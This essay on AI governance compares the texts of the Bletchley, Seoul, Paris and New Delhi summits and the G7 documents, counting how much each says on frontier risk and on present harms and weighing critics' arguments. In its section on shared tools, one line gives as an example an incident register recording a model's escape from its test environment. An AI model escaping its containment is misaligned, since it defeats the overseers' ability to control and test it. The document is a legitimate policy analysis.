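The sorting and the counts are the author's own, based on the UK government's copy of the Bletchley text, the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement, the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris text and the two texts published by the G7. The New Delhi wording comes from the article *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), which reproduces the declaration in full.

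The fifth paragraph of the Paris statement shows how the rule works. The signatories first say that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety". They then praise the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and note the commitments made there, before promising to keep working on information integrity and transparency. The part about the earlier summits takes up 33 of the 69 words, slightly less than half, so the paragraph counts as general. Classifying it under frontier risk would raise the Paris figure from zero to one, but only by counting praise for past work.

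| Text | Total | Frontier risk | Present harms and rights | Access and development | Growth and adoption | Environment | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Conduct, October 2023 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 19 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
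| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| G7 ministers' declaration, May 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

No summit text has more than one paragraph on present harms. In Seoul, ministers mentioned privacy, accountability and copyright only in paragraphs about other subjects. Almost half of the paragraphs in the New Delhi text are about access.

The Code has a zero for frontier risk because its first action combines frontier risks with social ones, and neither concern fills more than half of it. Most of the other general actions, such as reporting incidents, would help with either kind of risk.

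Some paragraphs are hard to classify. The Seoul paragraph on AI safety institutes counts as frontier risk because the institutes' job is to test advanced models, but the ministers wrote there about AI safety in general. Reclassifying it would reduce Seoul's frontier-risk count from seven to six without changing the pattern. The counts also ignore length, and the G7 ministers' 2026 paragraphs are much longer than those from New Delhi.

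### Mentions, duties, deadlines and money

The next table separates mentions from duties because governments can write at length about a subject without committing anyone to anything. A mention names a subject or welcomes someone else's work on it, while a duty assigns a specific task to a specific party. All the duties are voluntary.

| Text | Frontier risk | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Conduct | Duty | Duty |
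| Bletchley Declaration | Duty | Mention |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Duty with a deadline | Mention |
| Paris Statement | None | Mention |
| New Delhi Declaration | None | Mention |
| G7 ministers' declaration, 2026 | Duty with a deadline | Duty |

None of the six texts includes a pledge of a specific sum of money. The Seoul deadline applied to the proposals on risk thresholds. The G7 ministers gave themselves until the end of France's presidency to start discussions on comparing risk assessments, and holding one meeting could fulfill that commitment.

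At Bletchley Park, governments mentioned present harms but took on duties only for frontier risk. The Paris platform for public interest AI counts as a mention, not a duty, because its founding members had already launched it. According to eTrade for all, the signatories in Paris wrote "must" where diplomats more often write "should". The word appears in the principle that countries must have ownership of their own transition strategies, so the firmest wording in the text protects national freedom of action.

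*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a duty on an institution from a right that an affected person can invoke. It tests a policy by asking who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the result. The test is meant for laws and plans at any level, including those of international bodies.

Governments answer the first question in several of the six texts, and the Code partly answers the second by encouraging developers to document reported incidents. None of the texts specifies where a person can complain about a decision or who could reverse it. The closest provision is the Code's recommendation of accessible ways to report vulnerabilities, but that covers weaknesses in a system rather than decisions about individuals, such as wrongly refusing someone a loan.

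### What published analyses found

Other writers have compared these documents, mostly by counting words, as Singh and colleagues did with references to AI safety. *AI Summitry*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, makes a similar comparison and adds that New Delhi's commons, playbooks and guiding principles create no firm expectations on testing, disclosure or liability. CEPA thinks this is why so many countries could agree.

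*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) examines the G7's texts over a longer period. The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in 1982, in an address by François Mitterrand, then almost disappeared until 2016. For the next few years leaders and ministers wrote mostly about benefits. They turned to risk in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and returned to prosperity in 2025. The leaders' 2025 AI statement does not contain the word "safety". The leaders worried mainly about pressure on power grids and about some people missing out on the technology. Kraus wrote in August 2025, before frontier risk returned to the G7's agenda.

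Word counts can be misleading. In their 2026 declaration, the G7 ministers wrote about "secure" AI and used "safety" only when discussing children online. Counting "safety" would therefore capture what they wrote about protecting minors but miss their sentence on chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) points out that the Bletchley Park summit, which many critics remember as narrow, also repeated a familiar agenda. All the issues that governments there called critically important, except manipulated or deceptive content, had already appeared in earlier agreements such as the OECD's AI principles. The warning about frontier models was new. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, treats Seoul as an early sign of the turn from safety to action, because innovation joined the agenda there. The counts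 only partly support this, since ministers in Seoul added three paragraphs on growth but also wrote more about frontier risk than governments had at Bletchley Park.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic study, but it covers no texts from the AI summits or the G7. It combines manual coding with software that groups sentences by topic to analyse 13 texts from the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe, 61% of them issued by EU bodies. It identifies 157 concepts and sorts them into ten themes. No comparable study of the summit and Hiroshima texts seems to exist.

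### Did frontier risk draw attention from people already harmed?

The people who wrote to Rishi Sunak before the Bletchley Park summit thought it focused too much on frontier risk. Some evidence supports them, because most recorded harm is of a more ordinary kind. Zeng and colleagues report that documented AI incidents worldwide rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% of them concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability.

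These figures call for some caution, because a count can rise with better reporting as well as with more harm. They also cannot settle priorities, because incident records leave out catastrophes that have not happened.

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, in *Frontier AI, Power and the Public Interest*, object to language that presents generative AI as a historic transformation and to the connection between that language and corporate power. They argue that the voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch institutes that followed were far too weak for the problem governments claimed to be solving. *AI Safety* (2024), which calls AI safety necessary but insufficient, adds a warning about a more pro-innovation approach. When 29 countries in the Global Partnership on AI met in New Delhi in December 2023, they put "safe" first among their adjectives for AI. But they wrote in a more pro-innovation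 style than governments had at Bletchley Park, which implied that some compromise on safety might be necessary.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The claim assumes that such talk raises investment and hype, makes technology executives more prominent, and lets companies steer public debate towards the future. For each supposed effect, one can ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it then draws attention away from present harms. The argument is weak in several places. For example, executives are not the only people warning of extinction, and some of the behaviour that critics blame on such warnings is common in any profitable market.

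Present harms did not gain space at the later summits once frontier risk had dropped out. They had one paragraph in Paris, on jobs, and none in New Delhi. By this rough test, the critics of 2023 were wrong that frontier risk was crowding out present harms, or at least that removing it would give them more space.

They can reasonably reply that the companies were the constant factor as the agenda changed. *Reframing Impact*, an essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research institute, describes an agenda diluted from safety to action to impact, and notes that technology executives attend the summits while ignoring other global forums on AI. Debates about their most powerful products, or about spreading those products, suit these executives better than a debate about liability. This account fits the texts but is weaker than it seems, because companies also signed the Seoul commitments,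 which could in principle have forced them to stop developing a model.

The critics' complaint about who gets to take part has held up better than their complaint about the subject. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* found that the New Delhi summit gave civil society more ways to participate, but not yet meaningful influence over decisions.

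### Did a wider agenda weaken the forum for severe risk?

Velasco and colleagues make the fullest case for keeping the summits on advanced AI. They argue that no other forum is devoted to such systems, and they credit the early meetings with strengthening the safety teams inside AI companies. They describe three possible scopes. A summit could cover only the governance of advanced AI, also cover the opportunities it brings, or extend further to general questions such as work and culture. They place Seoul in the middle category and Paris in the broadest. The broadest scope brings in many technology companies that do not build advanced systems, which makes it harder to reach agreement about those systems.

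Transformer's *Leaked*, an article on the draft statement for the Paris summit, criticizes the draft for building on none of the earlier commitments, including the work on thresholds. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the meeting turned to boosterism when it should have continued the work on frontier AI.

A narrow subject may also make some agreements easier. China's participation at Bletchley Park was highly uncertain until shortly before the summit, and *Securing the Future of GenAI* takes the eventual agreement as a sign that inclusive forums can work if they keep fairly closely to safety and security. However, China has since endorsed two much broader texts, so its support does not depend on a narrow subject.

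Governments of poorer countries have reason to resist the argument for devoting summits to severe risk. The UN secretary-general said that most developing nations were "left out in the cold" on AI while a few companies and countries raced ahead, and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" (United Nations). Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) welcomed the move from narrow safety strategies towards inclusion, equity and development, after years of summits hosted by richer countries. At a summit devoted to severe risk, most of the world would be discussing products that it neither makes nor can afford. Those countries would have little reason to keep attending, and their cooperation would matter if a dangerous model spread.

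The counts also raise a problem for the argument, because Seoul had the most paragraphs on frontier risk of any text despite a wide agenda with separate parts on innovation and inclusivity. Hosts and governments pushed severe risk out later, for their own reasons; the wider agenda had not done so by itself. Kraus traces the change to the new American administration, competition with China, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. France changed course before Donald Trump's election, when it joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral.

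Velasco and colleagues can answer that the Seoul summit proves their point, because Britain was still co-chairing and safety had its own section. Their proposed separate track would protect safety in the same way, whoever hosts. This argument is persuasive about summit structure, but a protected track can still produce paragraphs without substance if the governments in it no longer want limits on developers.

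### Do both concerns need the same tools?

Some researchers think the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety is partly unnecessary. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied 3,555 papers, about half from two AI ethics conferences and half from the AI safety literature. A language model scored most of them from 1 to 4 on how far they engaged with the other field and how far they combined its concerns with their own. It classed 95.4% as disengaged, meaning they ignored the other field or dealt with it only superficially. It classed 32 of the remaining 163 as openly hostile to the other field, 72 as coexisting with it, and 59 as looking for common problems while admitting disagreement.

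Ethics and safety researchers had similar worries about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Ethics researchers mostly studied injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two communities cooperate on shared problems, but do not expect them to merge or agree on values.

Three tools illustrate the common ground:

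- **Testing.** An outside tester needs access to the model and permission to publish, whether the subject is racial bias or help with a pathogen.
- **Incident reports.** One register could hold both a chatbot's harmful medical advice and a model's escape from its test environment.
- **Public oversight.** A regulator with the power to demand documents can use it for either purpose.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also notes that one governance capability may help with several risks. Much of this capability remains to be built. The report gives scores of around one-quarter for reporting incidents and near misses and under 30% for sharing risk information across borders. Governments that disagree about priorities could still build both capabilities.

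But the tools do not serve everyone equally well. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and read 49 governance documents from 19 American states. For the state's own AI systems, they found that duties to make the systems visible to officials were already in force, while AI-specific ways to challenge and correct a decision remained advisory. One state framework tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but says it creates no enforceable right. Similarly, federal agencies still have to list their uses of AI, but in April 2025 the government dropped requirements to give people notice and let them opt out.

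A register can give an official watching for severe risk the information they mainly need, yet do nothing for someone wrongly denied a benefit, who needs a remedy. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and public plans may build trust in a government before people have any binding way to challenge it.

Supporters of shared tools can fairly defend starting with tools that make problems visible, since a claimant has little to challenge without a record, and North Carolina has named who is responsible for its missing protections and set dates for them. But shared tools help with both frontier risk and social wellbeing only by finding problems. Correcting those problems takes separate rights, which testing for bioweapons does not create.

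### Whether the Hiroshima texts escaped the choice

The G7's Code comes closest to putting the idea of shared tools into practice. Under action 3, a developer tests a model and then reports on safety, security, fairness and privacy together, without having to rank them. To that extent, the G7 avoided choosing between frontier risk and social wellbeing, and its ministers never had to argue over whether bias or weapons should come first.

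When time and staff are short, a developer with ten testers still has to decide how many will look for discrimination and how many for biological dangers. The G7 leaves that decision to the company. However, the Code gives somewhat more weight to systemic risks, since its wording on them in action 1 is firmer than its wording on privacy and copyright in action 11.

The G7 Code's scope also favours frontier risk. The Code applies to the most advanced systems, but many of the harms that worried critics in 2023 come from simpler ones, such as an algorithm that ranks job applicants. The Code therefore lists present harms but doesn't cover many of the products that cause them.

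Combining the concerns also created a political problem. Kraus notes that the Code covers misinformation, diversity and climate change, topics the Trump administration wanted removed from an American guide to managing AI risk. The administration's AI plan also criticised "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". Kraus feared that such suspicion might spread to every discussion of AI risk. That fear was overstated in one respect, since the United States joined the other G7 ministers in commending the revised reporting scheme in May 2026. By October, however, discrimination and threats to democracy had dropped out of the ministers' discussion of frontier risks.

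On balance, the G7 did more to avoid ranking the two concerns than to reconcile them. It could have done better without ranking them by setting a minimum for each of the seven risks, such as one published test result for every significant release. Companies would still have decided where to do more, but they could not have ignored half the list and claimed to follow the Code.
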